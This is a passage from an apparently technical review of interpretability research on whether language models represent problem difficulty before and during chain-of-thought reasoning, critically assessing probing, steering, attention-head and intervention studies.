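The fall in the GSM8K probes' performance is harder to dismiss. The labels stayed the same and the researchers fitted new probes at each step, so neither a changed label nor a simple rotation can explain it. The information in those layers did become harder to read with a linear probe. Runwal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning barely changed the states overall, but this is compatible with the fall because CKA can miss the loss of a single direction.

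But the GSM8K labels measure how often other language models fail, so the result doesn't show that the model lost information about its own failures. It also comes from one run of one small model. Distillation from the same starting model had little effect on the best GSM8K score, which is 0.454 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 0.440 for its distilled version. Either reinforcement learning affects this signal differently than distillation does, or the decline in the early and middle layers didn't extend to the layers where the probe works best.

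### Steering towards "easier"

Lugoloobi and Russell also used the AMC probe's direction to steer Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH500, at strengths from −3 (easier) to +3 (harder). Steering towards "easier" raised accuracy on easy, medium and hard problems, with the largest gains at −3. It also shortened the answers and made the model write more Python code. Steering towards "harder" lengthened the answers and lowered accuracy on medium and hard problems, except at +1, where accuracy on hard problems rose.

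In one of their examples, the model must find how many positive numbers there are if they sum to 96, their squares sum to 144 and their cubes sum to 216. Since 144² = 96 × 216, the numbers must all be equal, so each is 1.5 and there are 64. Without steering, the model repeated the fragment "legitim" until it ran out of space. With steering at −3, it wrote some code and answered 64.

The example suggests that steering may have worked by stopping the model from getting stuck in a loop. This would raise accuracy and shorten answers whether or not the vector changed how the model represents difficulty. Lugoloobi and Russell don't describe a comparison with random vectors of the same size, which might break loops just as well. They also steered only this one model.

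### A model's own success, on the same problems

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) avoids the mismatch between AMC and GSM8K by using both kinds of label on the same AMC problems. Each problem has a human difficulty score and a measure of how often each model solved it. The researchers made 50 attempts per problem with two Qwen2.5-Math models and five attempts per problem with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model with low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. They chose the layer and token position on separate validation problems, then tested each chosen probe once on 2,975 other problems.

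Probes again predicted human difficulty better than they predicted the model's own success rate. The correlations ranged from 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty and from 0.40 to 0.64 for success rate. Noisy labels can't be the main reason for the gap, because it was also large for the Qwen models, whose success rates are fairly precise because they are based on 50 attempts.

The probes for a model's own success still captured information that human difficulty scores don't. When the label was whether GPT-OSS's most common answer in five attempts was correct, the probe predicted failures better than the human scores at every effort setting.

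More reasoning effort made GPT-OSS more accurate but made its success harder to predict. The table also includes two baselines that don't use the model's hidden states. One uses only the words in the question, giving more weight to rarer ones, and the other uses only the question's length.

| | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on AMC problems | 60.3% | 77.8% | 83.7% |
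| Human difficulty, from hidden states | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty, from words | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Own success rate, from hidden states | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Own success rate, from words | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Own success rate, from length | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

The correlation between the human scores and the difficulty that the success probe predicted also fell, from about 0.65 at low effort to about 0.45 at high effort. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that extra reasoning fundamentally changes how a model represents difficulty.

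### A changed label can look like a changed representation

Changes in the labels could explain the hidden-state probe's whole decline more simply, without any change in the model's states. A question contains the same words at every effort setting, yet the word baseline's correlation with the model's success fell from 0.42 to 0.25. Only a change in the labels can have caused that fall, which is proportionally larger than the hidden-state probe's (about 40% compared with 31%).

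For example, suppose a probe ranks five questions from hardest to easiest, and the model solves them 0, 20, 60, 80 and 100% of the time at low effort. The rankings agree exactly, so their correlation is 1. At high effort, the model solves the hardest question 80% of the time and the others every time. The probe's scores haven't changed, but four of the solve rates are now tied and the correlation is only 0.71. If the question solved 80% of the time is the second-hardest instead, the correlation is 0.35.

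With only five attempts per question, GPT-OSS's labels at high effort probably have both problems. Many questions tie at 100%, and which of the others score lower is partly due to chance. The probe for predicted difficulty is also trained on these new labels, so its predictions would move away from human difficulty even if the hidden states were identical.

The states can differ between settings because GPT-OSS receives the effort setting before the question. Researchers could test for a real change by using the same labels for both settings, for example by trying to predict low-effort success from high-effort states. If the correlation stayed near 0.58, the high-effort states would still contain that information. The study's closest test is its probe for human difficulty, whose labels don't depend on the setting, and its score hardly changed.

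Lugoloobi and colleagues also report a fall on other mathematics problems. For success by majority vote over five attempts, the probe's AUC dropped from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort. This is an average over three test sets that behaved very differently:

| Test set | Problems | AUC, low effort | AUC, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.848 | 0.855 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.767 | 0.680 |
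| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.731 | 0.375 |

Most of the drop comes from AIME 2025. GPT-OSS solved 28 of its 30 problems at high effort, so the AUC of 0.375 comes from comparing two failures with 28 successes, or 56 pairs. On MATH, the largest set, the AUC didn't fall.

The same two failures underlie another finding in the paper. A small neural network reached an average AUC of 0.76 at high effort, which Lugoloobi and colleagues take as a sign that the success signal survived in a nonlinear form. But the network beat the linear probe only on AIME, where it reached an AUC of 0.858, and did worse on MATH and GSM8K.

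### Predicting the success of a distilled model

The study also compares four versions of Qwen2.5-7B. On MATH, the AUC for predicting a model's own success was 0.77 for the base model, 0.84 for the instruction-tuned model, 0.85 for the mathematics model and 0.74 for the R1-distilled model. On GSM8K, the distilled model was again lowest, at 0.64, compared with 0.78 for the instruction-tuned model.

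Each model again has its own labels, and the distilled model solves 91.4% of the MATH problems, compared with 82.7% for the mathematics model. High accuracy doesn't always make failures hard to predict, since GPT-OSS at high effort solves 92.0% of the same problems and has an AUC of 0.855. The distilled model's states, or the kind of problem it still fails, must also contribute to its lower AUC.

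The distilled model's probe also transferred poorly. When Lugoloobi and colleagues fitted it on MATH and applied it to GSM8K, the AUC was 0.515, which is close to chance, compared with 0.72 for the mathematics model's probe. The AUC for GPT-OSS at high effort was 0.69, so reasoning models don't all have this weakness.

The length of GPT-OSS's chain of thought tracked how hard people find a problem more closely than how likely the model was to fail it. The model wrote more on problems that people find hard, even ones it solved reliably, and this tendency grew with reasoning effort.

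The success probes are good enough to route each question to the cheapest model likely to solve it. On MATH, a router based on the probes reached 92.1% accuracy for $12.56, while GPT-OSS at high effort reached 92.0% for $40.00. But much of that saving is available without probes, because GPT-OSS at medium effort reached 91.4% for $11.78.

### Attention heads that respond to difficulty

The probes discussed so far show how well researchers can read difficulty, but not which parts of the model produce the signal. Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, traced the signal to individual attention heads. They first fitted a linear probe to the final-layer state at the last prompt token, using mathematics problems from DeepMath rated from 3 to 9 for difficulty.

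They call these ratings human annotations, but GPT-4o produced them. He, Liang and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepMath-103K* that they had GPT-4o rate each problem six times, following guidelines from a mathematics education site, and averaged the ratings. Each label is therefore GPT-4o's estimate of how hard people would find the problem.

Lee and colleagues report correlations with these ratings of 0.85 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 0.87 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 0.82 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The reasoning-tuned DeepSeek model scores slightly higher than the other two. After they controlled for topic, prompt length and the model's uncertainty about its first word, the correlations fell to 0.10, 0.43 and 0.29, respectively. In the instruction-tuned Qwen model, most of what the probe detects overlaps with these simpler properties of the question.

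To find the heads involved, they set the output of all but one attention head in a layer to zero and measured how far the remaining output pointed along the probe's direction. They averaged this measure over problems rated 9 and over problems rated 3, then subtracted the second average from the first. A large positive difference marks a head that responds to hard problems, and a large negative one marks a head that responds to easy problems. The pattern was clearest in the final layer, where heads 10 to 13 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct responded to easy problems and heads 7, 8, 16 and 23 to hard ones. Llama showed no clear pattern apart from one head that responded to hard problems.

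### Testing the heads

To raise the probe's difficulty predictions, Lee and colleagues then doubled the output of the "hard" heads and cut that of the "easy" heads to a tenth while the model ran. The average prediction rose from 2.7 to 3.8 for problems rated 3 and from 9.6 to 10.2 for problems rated 9. The opposite change lowered the predictions to 1.6 and 7.1.

This result was almost guaranteed, because the researchers had chosen the heads for their effect on the probe's score. Lee and colleagues also ran a fairer test, in which they chose the heads on one set of problems and measured the effect on another set with a separately trained probe. The table shows how much predicted difficulty shifted when they tried to make problems look easier, along with the shifts for randomly chosen heads and for heads with similarly strong outputs.

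| Heads changed | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | −0.135 | −0.653 | −0.273 |
| Similar strength | −0.158 | +0.537 | −0.056 |
| Random | −0.370 | −0.073 | +0.010 |

The selected heads had the expected effect in the distilled model and in Llama. In the instruction-tuned Qwen model, where the researchers first identified the pattern, random heads had a larger effect than the selected ones. When the researchers tried to make problems look harder, the selected heads lowered the predicted difficulty by 0.045 in Qwen and raised it by only 0.003 in Llama. In the distilled model, the selected heads raised it by 0.379, but other heads of similar strength raised it by 0.833. The selected heads seem to carry some information about difficulty in some models, but the evidence that they specialise in it is weak.

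Their effect on behaviour is just as unclear. In the first test, making problems rated 3 look harder shortened Qwen's answers from 809 tokens to 692, which Lee and colleagues interpret as the model giving up early. In the later test, making problems look easier shortened its answers by 108 tokens, and making them look harder lengthened them slightly compared with changing heads of similar strength. In the distilled model, both changes gave shorter answers than the same comparison. The selected heads do influence answer length, but not as a single scale from easy to hard would predict.

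### What distillation changed

In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, heads 10 to 13 showed the reverse pattern, responding to hard problems instead of easy ones, and some other heads changed too. Lee and colleagues conclude that training redistributed the model's perception of difficulty without eliminating it. This would fit the re-encoding outcome, in which the signal has moved but a new probe works as well as the original did.

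However, reasoning training may not be the cause. The distilled model comes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, not from the instruction-tuned model in the comparison, so Qwen's additional mathematics training could have reversed the heads before DeepSeek's distillation began. Running the same analysis on Qwen2.5-Math-7B would test this. As in the comparison by Wang and colleagues, the change may also partly reflect how each model begins its answer, because the probe uses the final layer.

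Lee and colleagues also applied their DeepMath probes, without refitting them, to the 500 problems in MATH500, which have difficulty levels from 1 to 5. The rank correlation between predicted difficulty and level was 0.47 for the instruction-tuned Qwen model and 0.41 for Llama, but only 0.25 for the distilled model. From level 1 to level 5, the average prediction rose by 2.2 points in the instruction-tuned Qwen model and by 0.6 in the distilled one. Lee and colleagues suggest that distillation compresses the differences between easy and hard problems, but compression alone wouldn't lower a rank correlation. The distilled model had the highest correlation on DeepMath itself, so its probe may instead have learned a pattern specific to DeepMath problems, much as its success probe did on MATH.

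### Which sense of difficulty survives

In these studies, a newly trained linear probe can read human difficulty about equally well from models with and without reasoning training. The evidence is strongest for mathematics, where five distilled models match their instruction-tuned counterparts and the signal persisted throughout a reinforcement learning run. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) also finds that the signal at the end of the prompt is no stronger in reasoning models. It is less certain that the signal always keeps its direction, because the distilled Qwen model's probes transferred poorly.

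How difficult a question is for a model usually becomes harder to predict as the model's reasoning improves, but none of these studies shows that the model has lost the information. The success labels change as the model changes, and where they stay fixed, as in the GRPO run, they describe other models' failures. The human-difficulty result may not extend to lure items, since a probe that ranks competition problems correctly may still miss the trap in the bat-and-ball problem.

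## Difficulty signals while the chain is being written

A chain of thought can't change the hidden states on the question, but each token in the chain has its own hidden states, so a model could build a new representation of difficulty while it reasons. Probes applied only to the prompt would miss it. Researchers who look for it in the chain have to control for length, because models usually write more on harder problems, and anything that varies with length will therefore seem to track difficulty.

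### Six matched pairs, followed through the chain

*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* compares six matched pairs of reasoning-tuned and instruction-tuned models while they write. In four pairs, the reasoning model is an R1-distilled Qwen or Llama. The other two pairs are QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and Phi-4-Reasoning with Phi-4. Each model attempted every problem five times, and the researchers saved its hidden states at five layers for every tenth token.

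The problems were 500 programming tasks from Codeforces, 500 competition problems from MATH and 500 Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems. A SAT problem lists conditions on statements that can each be true or false, and the model has to decide whether any combination of true and false values meets all the conditions. For example, "A or B", "not A" and "not B" can't all hold, so that list is unsatisfiable. The lists in the study had 4 to 45 conditions.

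The researchers calculated difficulty scores by applying item response theory to the results of 32 models, including the 11 in the matched pairs. The scores therefore measure how hard the problems are for models in general, not for people. Their rank correlations with Codeforces ratings, MATH levels and the number of SAT conditions range from 0.42 to 0.56. Both models in a pair start from the same scores, which avoids the changing labels that complicated the comparison of GPT-OSS's effort settings.

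### Directness, and why length distorts it

The hidden states at one layer form a path, with one point for each sampled token. The study mainly measures the path's directness, which is the straight-line distance between its first and last points divided by the total distance travelled. A path that never turns has a directness of 1.

Longer paths are less direct regardless of difficulty. If every step has length 1 and a random direction, a path of n steps ends about √n from its starting point, so its directness is about √n/n = 1/√n, or 0.1 for 100 steps and 0.05 for 400. If a model's states moved at random and it wrote four times as much on hard problems, its paths would be half as direct on those problems.

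To correct for this, the researchers fitted a line for each model and layer,

directness = β₀ + β₁ log N,

where N is the number of tokens in the chain, and subtracted the line's prediction from each problem's value. If a problem's directness is 0.06 and the line predicts 0.05 for chains of that length, its corrected value is +0.01. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the corrected values and difficulty.

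On Codeforces, correcting for length changed the reasoning models' median correlation from −0.73 to +0.41. Harder programming problems had less direct paths overall, but those paths were more direct than their length predicted.

| Problems | Reasoning-tuned models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Codeforces | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| MATH | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| SAT | +0.26 | +0.24 |

These are the median correlations after the correction. The two kinds of model differ clearly only on the programming problems. On SAT problems, the paths of both kinds depend on difficulty to about the same extent, so reasoning training isn't necessary for the effect.

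Variation in how sharply the path bends showed a similar pattern on Codeforces. The corrected correlation between this variation and difficulty was −0.52 for the reasoning models and −0.02 for the others, so the reasoning models' paths bent more evenly on harder problems.

### How far to trust the correction

The Codeforces difference appeared at all five layers. It was already present in the first tenth of the chain, so it didn't build up gradually as the model worked. The reasoning models' median correlation was +0.40 among correct attempts but only +0.10 among incorrect ones.

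The choice of correction matters more. Replacing log N with 1/√N hardly changed the results. But when the researchers took logarithms of both directness and length, the results were uncorrelated with those from the main correction (a rank correlation of −0.003). When they compared only chains of similar length, the results were negatively correlated with those from the main correction (−0.62). They report that the gap between reasoning models and baselines remained under all four corrections, though its size varied. They consider the measure of bending more stable, yet its median for the reasoning models on Codeforces ranged from −0.50 to −0.02 across the corrections. The evidence for a difference in movement on programming problems is therefore suggestive, and the size of the difference is uncertain.

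The comparison is also partly between a long deliberation and a short introduction. For a reasoning model, the researchers measured the path inside the marked thinking block. An instruction-tuned model has no such block, so they used the text before its first piece of code. This was typically 38% of the response for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, compared with 91% for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. However, moving the cut-off changed the baselines' correlations by 0.09 on average and 0.22 at most, too little to close a gap of 0.45.

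Three small language models labelled every sentence of the Codeforces chains by what the reasoning model was doing. In the four R1-distilled models, how often the model switched strategy or expressed doubt accounted statistically for most or all of the link between difficulty and corrected directness. In Phi-4-Reasoning, how often the model checked results did so instead. So a more direct path doesn't mean the written argument went straight to the answer. The labels and the paths come from the same texts, and the analysis can't show which one shapes the other.

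### Reading difficulty at a single point

Directness describes a whole path. To find out how well difficulty can be read from individual states, the researchers fitted linear probes at the end of the prompt and at ten evenly spaced positions in the chain. They scored the probes with R², which compares a probe's errors with those of someone who guesses the average difficulty every time:

R² = 1 − Σ(bᵢ − b̂ᵢ)² / Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²,

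where bᵢ is the difficulty of problem i, b̂ᵢ is the probe's prediction and b̄ is the average difficulty. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means no improvement on guessing the average.

R² is stricter than the rank correlations that Lugoloobi and Russell reported. Suppose four problems have difficulties of −3, −1, 1 and 3, and a probe predicts −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The probe ranks the problems perfectly, so the Spearman correlation is 1. But its squared errors add up to 5, and the squared distances of the true difficulties from their average add up to 20, so R² is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75.

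At the end of the prompt, reasoning training made almost no difference on Codeforces. The gap in R² between a reasoning model and its baseline was close to zero, positive in some pairs and negative in others.

During generation, difficulty was harder to predict from the reasoning models' activations than from those of their instruction-tuned baselines. On SAT problems, the best R² at any layer and position ranged from 0.16 to 0.33 for the reasoning models and from 0.36 to 0.50 for the baselines. On Codeforces, the reasoning models ranged from 0.22 for R1-Distill-Llama-8B to 0.37 for Phi-4-Reasoning. The paper gives the Codeforces baselines only as differences within pairs, and the baseline scored higher in every pair. Activations from all of these models still predicted difficulty much better than five surface features of the question, such as its length, which reached an R² of about 0.04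 on Codeforces.

The difficulty signal within the chain appears weaker after reasoning training, but the correction for length could produce this result. Before fitting the probes, the researchers removed from both the hidden states and the difficulty scores everything that the length of the model's own chain could predict. This leaves 36% of the variance in the scores (1 − 0.8²) if length and difficulty have a correlation of 0.8, and 91% if the correlation is 0.3. The two models in a pair therefore start with the same difficulty scores but end up with different corrected ones, which are probably harder to predict for the model whose chain length follows difficulty more closely. Fitting the probes again without the correction would show how much of the gap between the models comes from it.

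The researchers averaged the hidden states over the five attempts at each problem, which may also put reasoning models at a disadvantage. Halfway through a long chain, the model may be testing an idea in one attempt and starting over in another, so averaging the states could blur a signal that is clear in each.

### Movement can depend on difficulty when no linear probe can read it

A weaker probe result is compatible with a stronger link between difficulty and movement. Suppose each hidden state is a single number and every path starts at 0 and covers a total distance of 10. Two hard problems end at 3 and −3, and two easy ones end at 1 and −1. The directness is 0.3 for both hard problems and 0.1 for both easy ones, which separates them perfectly. A linear probe on the final state still fails, as in the earlier example with 2 and −2, because the hard problems end farther from 0 but on opposite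 sides. Its AUC is 0.5, and its R² can't rise above 0.

The researchers tested whether the movement in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was related to the difficulty that probes could read. They removed from the recorded states every direction that helped a linear probe predict difficulty, until the probe's R² on Codeforces fell from 0.215 to 0.012. The correlation between difficulty and corrected directness barely changed, from 0.4829 to 0.4828.

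This result is less decisive than it looks. The procedure removed only three directions from states with 3,584 dimensions, and that can hardly change the distances between points, whatever the directions represent. It also edited recorded states, so the model never had to reason without the signal.

Steering is a better test because it intervenes while the model is writing. The researchers added the probe's direction to the hidden states throughout the thinking block, at strengths from −3 to +3, and compared this with adding a random direction or one at right angles to the probe's. None of the three had a consistent effect on the correlation or the length of the reasoning. But at a strength of zero, where the three conditions should match because nothing is added, the correlations were 0.53, 0.37 and 0.32. With that much noise, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Its measures,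 the shape and length of the reasoning, also don't show whether the difficulty direction helps the model reach correct answers.

### Other measures of the path

Chain length may also explain much of a more recent result. Masoomi, Bazzaz and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning*, measured the effective dimension of a chain's path, the smallest number of directions that capture a chosen share of its variance. On 86 MATH problems, this separated hard problems from easy ones with an AUC of 0.90 to 0.96 in three sizes of Qwen2.5. But a path of n points can't spread over more than n − 1 dimensions, so longer chains can score higher. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* includes the same kind of measure, with the share set at 90%. On Codeforces, that measure's median correlation with difficulty in reasoning models fell from 0.65 to 0.18 after the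 correction for length.

*Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (Furuya and Tanimura, 2026) found that hidden states in five reasoning models changed more from one token to the next when the model went on to answer correctly. The difference was largest on mathematics and science questions, and in Qwen3-4B it held among chains of similar length. It was weak in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but neither is matched to any of the five reasoning models, so the contrast may not come from reasoning training. The measure also tracks whether an attempt succeeds, which can vary when the same model tries the same problem twice, so it may not reflect the problem's difficulty.

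### A curved probe for the last layer

A probe can also fail because the information suits a different geometry from the one the probe assumes. *Hyperbolic Geometry of Reasoning* tests this for logical hierarchies, in which premises support conclusions that support further conclusions. If every statement has two others below it, the number of statements doubles at each level and reaches 1,024 at the tenth. A flat plane has too little room for such a tree, because a circle's circumference grows only in proportion to its radius. In hyperbolic space the circumference grows exponentially, so the branches fit.

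The study fitted ordinary and hyperbolic probes to DeepSeek-R1 and the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 on PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems. In DeepSeek-R1, the ordinary probes worked well at early layers but substantially worse at the last one, while the hyperbolic probes worked well throughout. The ordinary probes showed no such decline in Qwen2.5. The hierarchy therefore seems to remain in the last layer of DeepSeek-R1 in a form that ordinary probes can't recover well. At that layer, states from words that mark a reasoning step also encoded far more of the hierarchy than an average over all tokens did.

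DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 aren't a matched pair, so the decline could come from a difference in architecture or initial training. The study was a short workshop paper, according to *What Hyperbolic Geometry Reveals About How LLMs Reason*, a blog post by the study's author. It also tested logical structure, and a similar study of difficulty might give a different result. Even if the difficulty signal declined in the same way, that wouldn't explain the low R² values on SAT problems, because those come from the best of five layers.

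### Training improves written answers more than first impressions

Other studies have tracked information about the answer during the chain. A model's state can contain information about a problem's answer, its difficulty, both or neither. For example, a model might represent the bat-and-ball problem as a trap before it has worked out the answer, 5 cents, or reach that answer without representing the trap. Results about answers therefore can't settle whether the representation of difficulty changes, but they show how much new information the model's states can hold during the chain.

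*Reasoning as State Transition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a probe could identify the correct answer from a model's final-layer state, before and during reasoning. The study used seven versions of Qwen2.5-7B, including base, instruction-tuned, distilled and reinforcement-learning models. The tasks were puzzles about who lives in which house, chains of syllogisms, MATH problems and, for comparison, factual questions that need little reasoning. For each task, the table shows the probe's accuracy on the base model and the largest improvement among the other six versions.

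| True/false task | Probe accuracy, base model | Largest gain in probe accuracy | Largest gain in written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| House puzzles, hardest | 60.3% | 2.1 points | 30.1 points |
| Syllogism chains, hardest | 92.4% | 3.6 points | 20.0 points |
| MATH | 64.9% | 10.8 points | 49.1 points |
| Factual questions | 60.0% | 2.4 points | 10.8 points |

Further training improved the written answers much more than the initial states. Most gains in probe accuracy were below 5 points, and even on MATH, probe accuracy rose less than a quarter as much as written-answer accuracy. Experiments with Llama-3.1-8B and a smaller Qwen series gave similar results.

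Some of the difference has little to do with reasoning. On a multiple-choice version of the factual questions, written answers improved by as much as 32 points, which suggests that training partly taught models to give answers in the expected form. The MATH gain in probe accuracy may come from Qwen's extra mathematics training, since one of the six versions had that training and nothing else. The researchers also trained a few special input tokens and a small adjustment to the model's token vectors, so the probe isn't entirely passive. When they tested it on a model with random weights, it did little better than guessing on most tasks, but it reached 57% on some multiple-choice syllogisms, where guessing gives 25%.

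### What changes as the chain grows

On the house puzzles and MATH, the correct answer became easier to read as the chain went on, and the strongest reasoning models reached the highest accuracy. On the factual questions, accuracy stayed about the same. On the syllogisms, accuracy was nearly perfect at the start but generally fell during the chain, most of all in the strong reasoning models. A long chain can therefore make the correct answer harder to read when a single pass through the model has already made it available.

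Zhang and colleagues also found that the initial states poorly predicted whether the written answer would be right. On the hardest true/false tasks, they used the probability the probe assigned to the correct answer to predict the model's success. The AUC was only 0.51 to 0.59 before reasoning and 0.62 to 0.90 after the chain.

These low figures don't necessarily conflict with those of Lugoloobi and colleagues, whose probes predicted success on MATH from the prompt considerably better. Lugoloobi and colleagues looked for any sign that the model would succeed, while Zhang and colleagues looked only for the answer. The tasks also differed, since one was to check a proposed answer and the other was to solve the problem. Still, the comparison suggests that the state at the end of the prompt can contain a fair estimate of whether the model will succeed without containing much of the solution.

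To find out what changes the states, Zhang and colleagues had the instruction-tuned model read chains that other models had written. A probe could then read its answers from its states about as well as it could in the model that wrote the chain. A row of dots of the same length, a repeated question or a chain about another problem did not help. Even the base model's states improved when it read a chain from the full DeepSeek-R1. The text made more difference than the weights of the model reading it. Reasoning training seems to have taught the models to write text that leads to better states, more than it changed how they read a given text. Some of this is unsurprising, because a good chain often states the answer, which a probe can then find.

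### Arithmetic worked out on the page

*LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) used problems simple enough to show when each intermediate result appears, such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". The prompt included three solved examples, and the models copied their format, writing out B = 5 before A = 6. The researchers fitted a separate linear probe at every layer and token position to predict each variable's value, which was always a single digit.

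Before Qwen2.5-7B began its answer, a probe could read B correctly in at most 50.5% of such problems and A in 17.9%. Random guessing among ten digits would be right 10% of the time. The probe's accuracy reached 100% for both variables during the chain, and for each it passed 90% only in the equation where the model wrote the result. Eight other models, with 3 to 34 billion parameters, followed the same pattern. When a problem stated a value, as in "B = 2", the probe could read it perfectly before the chain began. If a variable played no part in the solution, its value never became easy to read, so the models may not have computed it.

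The researchers then ran the model on two problems with different numbers and copied hidden states from one run into the other. Replacing states in the later part of the chain often changed the final answer to that of the other problem, while replacing states on the question had little effect. But because they kept the written chain fixed, this test can't detect any influence the question's states have on what the model writes, which is where a difficulty signal would be most useful.

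None of these models was tuned for reasoning, and the examples determined the steps they wrote. Still, the experiment is a clear case where the information needed for the answer was mostly missing at the end of the prompt and appeared in new states as the model wrote.

### When the answer is readable before the text reveals it

A model mostly has to compute the arithmetic problems as it writes. On easier questions, the written reasoning can lag behind the model's internal computation. In *Reasoning Theater*, Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, tested DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B and several smaller R1-distilled models on multiple-choice questions. It tried to predict each model's final answer at points throughout its chain, using a probe on the hidden states, a prompt that forced the model to answer immediately, and a separate language model that read only the text so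 far.

On MMLU, a broad exam with many recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were well above chance from the start, while the model that read the text lagged behind. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of harder, multi-step science questions, all three began with low accuracy and improved at similar rates. Goodfire calls a mismatch between states and text "performative" reasoning, without implying deception.

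| Result of stopping early | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens saved, MMLU | 67.7% | 61.3% |
| Tokens saved, GPQA-Diamond | 33.4% | 26.1% |
| Share of original accuracy kept, MMLU | 96.7% | 94.9% |
| Share of original accuracy kept, GPQA-Diamond | 100.8% | 98.2% |

The savings come from stopping a chain once the probe's confidence in the answer reaches a threshold, which was 95% for DeepSeek-R1. For both models, about twice as much of the chain could be skipped on the easier questions. Chains in which the probe was less confident contained twice as many remarks such as "Wait", though individual remarks didn't reliably coincide with a change in the probe's prediction.

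MMLU and GPQA-Diamond questions differ in kind as well as difficulty, and an answer may be readable early just because the model can recall it. Goodfire's comparison of model sizes is more informative because it keeps the questions the same. On MMLU, the answer became readable earlier in larger models, while the smaller distilled models, for which the questions are harder, used more of the chain to reach it.

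Goodfire's best probes, which combined states from all the tokens so far, averaged 88% accuracy on MMLU, while linear probes on a single token never exceeded 32% (chance is 25%). Information in a chain can evidently be spread over many positions, so the low R² values for reasoning models on SAT problems might also understate what their states contain when taken together.

Goodfire's results suggest that the harder a question is for a model, the longer its answer takes to become readable. But this pattern spans the whole chain, and a model could produce it without any single state that represents the question as hard.

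## Interventions: does the state before reasoning still shape the answer?

A probe can read a property from a model's hidden states even if the model never uses that property. Suppose each prompt-end state has two coordinates, a and b, and both are 1 for lure items and −1 for controls. If the later layers use only b, a probe that reads a has an AUC of 1, but changing a has no effect on the answer.

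A fitted probe might give both coordinates equal weight, since either one separates the classes. Steering along the probe's direction would then change the answer, because half of the change is to b. Researchers can't tell from the probe's weights which part of the signal the model uses. They have to change something and see whether the answer changes too.

### What each intervention can show

Besides steering, researchers can use patching, which replaces a state with one that the model computed for another text. They can also edit the question or the chain, and the model then recomputes everything after the edit.

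| Intervention | If the answer changes | If the answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | The direction affects the answer, provided random vectors of the same length have less effect | The model may not use the direction, or the push was too weak or in the wrong place |
| Patching | The new state contains enough to change the answer from that position | The model may not use that information, or may get it from other positions or layers |
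| Editing the text | The answer depends on the edited text | The model may have another route to the answer, such as working it out again from the question |

When a model reasons before answering, its state at the end of the prompt can affect the answer by two routes. It influences the first words of the chain, which the model then builds on, and later positions can also draw on it directly through attention. Researchers test both routes when they change the state and let the model write a new chain, but only the second when they keep the written chain fixed, as Kudo and colleagues did with their arithmetic problems.

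### Changing the state before a direct answer

The prompt-end state has its clearest effect when the model answers immediately. Mehrafarin and Konstas raised accuracy by rotating this state towards chain states that had produced the correct answer. When they rotated it towards the average of the chain states that had failed, accuracy fell from 46% to 9% in Llama and from 52% to 16% in Qwen. In Llama, the averages of the successful and failed states are only about 27 degrees apart, so a fairly small change of direction can determine the answer. Some of this contrast follows from the method, because the researchers sorted the states by whether they produced the right answer.

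Mehrafarin and Konstas also tried to predict each question's helpful direction from the direct prompt alone, but answer accuracy stayed at the level of ordinary direct answering. Their experiment therefore shows that the position at the end of the prompt can control a direct answer, but it doesn't show that the original state there already contained the right answer. It also doesn't test difficulty, or what the same position does when a chain of thought follows.

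### A constraint the model represents but may not use

Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models answer "walk" because the distance is short, overlooking that the car has to be there. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) built 100 scenarios of this kind for *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*. Each has a version where the hidden constraint applies (the lure item), a version where it doesn't (the control), and a version that states it outright. A probe for whether the constraint applies therefore also separates lure items from controls, but it doesn't measure how hard either version is.

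Li and colleagues set three criteria for the hidden states at the end of the prompt, and added a patching test. A linear probe must be able to decode whether the constraint applies, it must work equally well on both kinds of prompt, and its score must be linked to the model's decision, measured as the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the tempting one.

| Test | Threshold | Qwen3-14B | GPT-OSS-20B |
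|---|---|---|---|
| Decodable: probe accuracy | Above 80% | 94.5% | 88.0% |
| Symmetric: accuracy gap between the two kinds of prompt | At most 5 points | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Linked to the decision: rank correlation | Above 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.224 |
| Patching, constraint applies: change in the decision measure | Above +1 | +6.38 | −0.07 |
| Patching, constraint doesn't apply: change in the decision measure | Between −1 and +1 | −0.84 | +0.03 |

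Both models meet the first two criteria but miss the third at the layer where the probe works best. Li and colleagues conclude that the models represent the constraint but don't reliably use it in the decision. At its best layer for this test, however, GPT-OSS reaches a correlation of 0.302, which Li and colleagues describe as below the threshold but is just above it.

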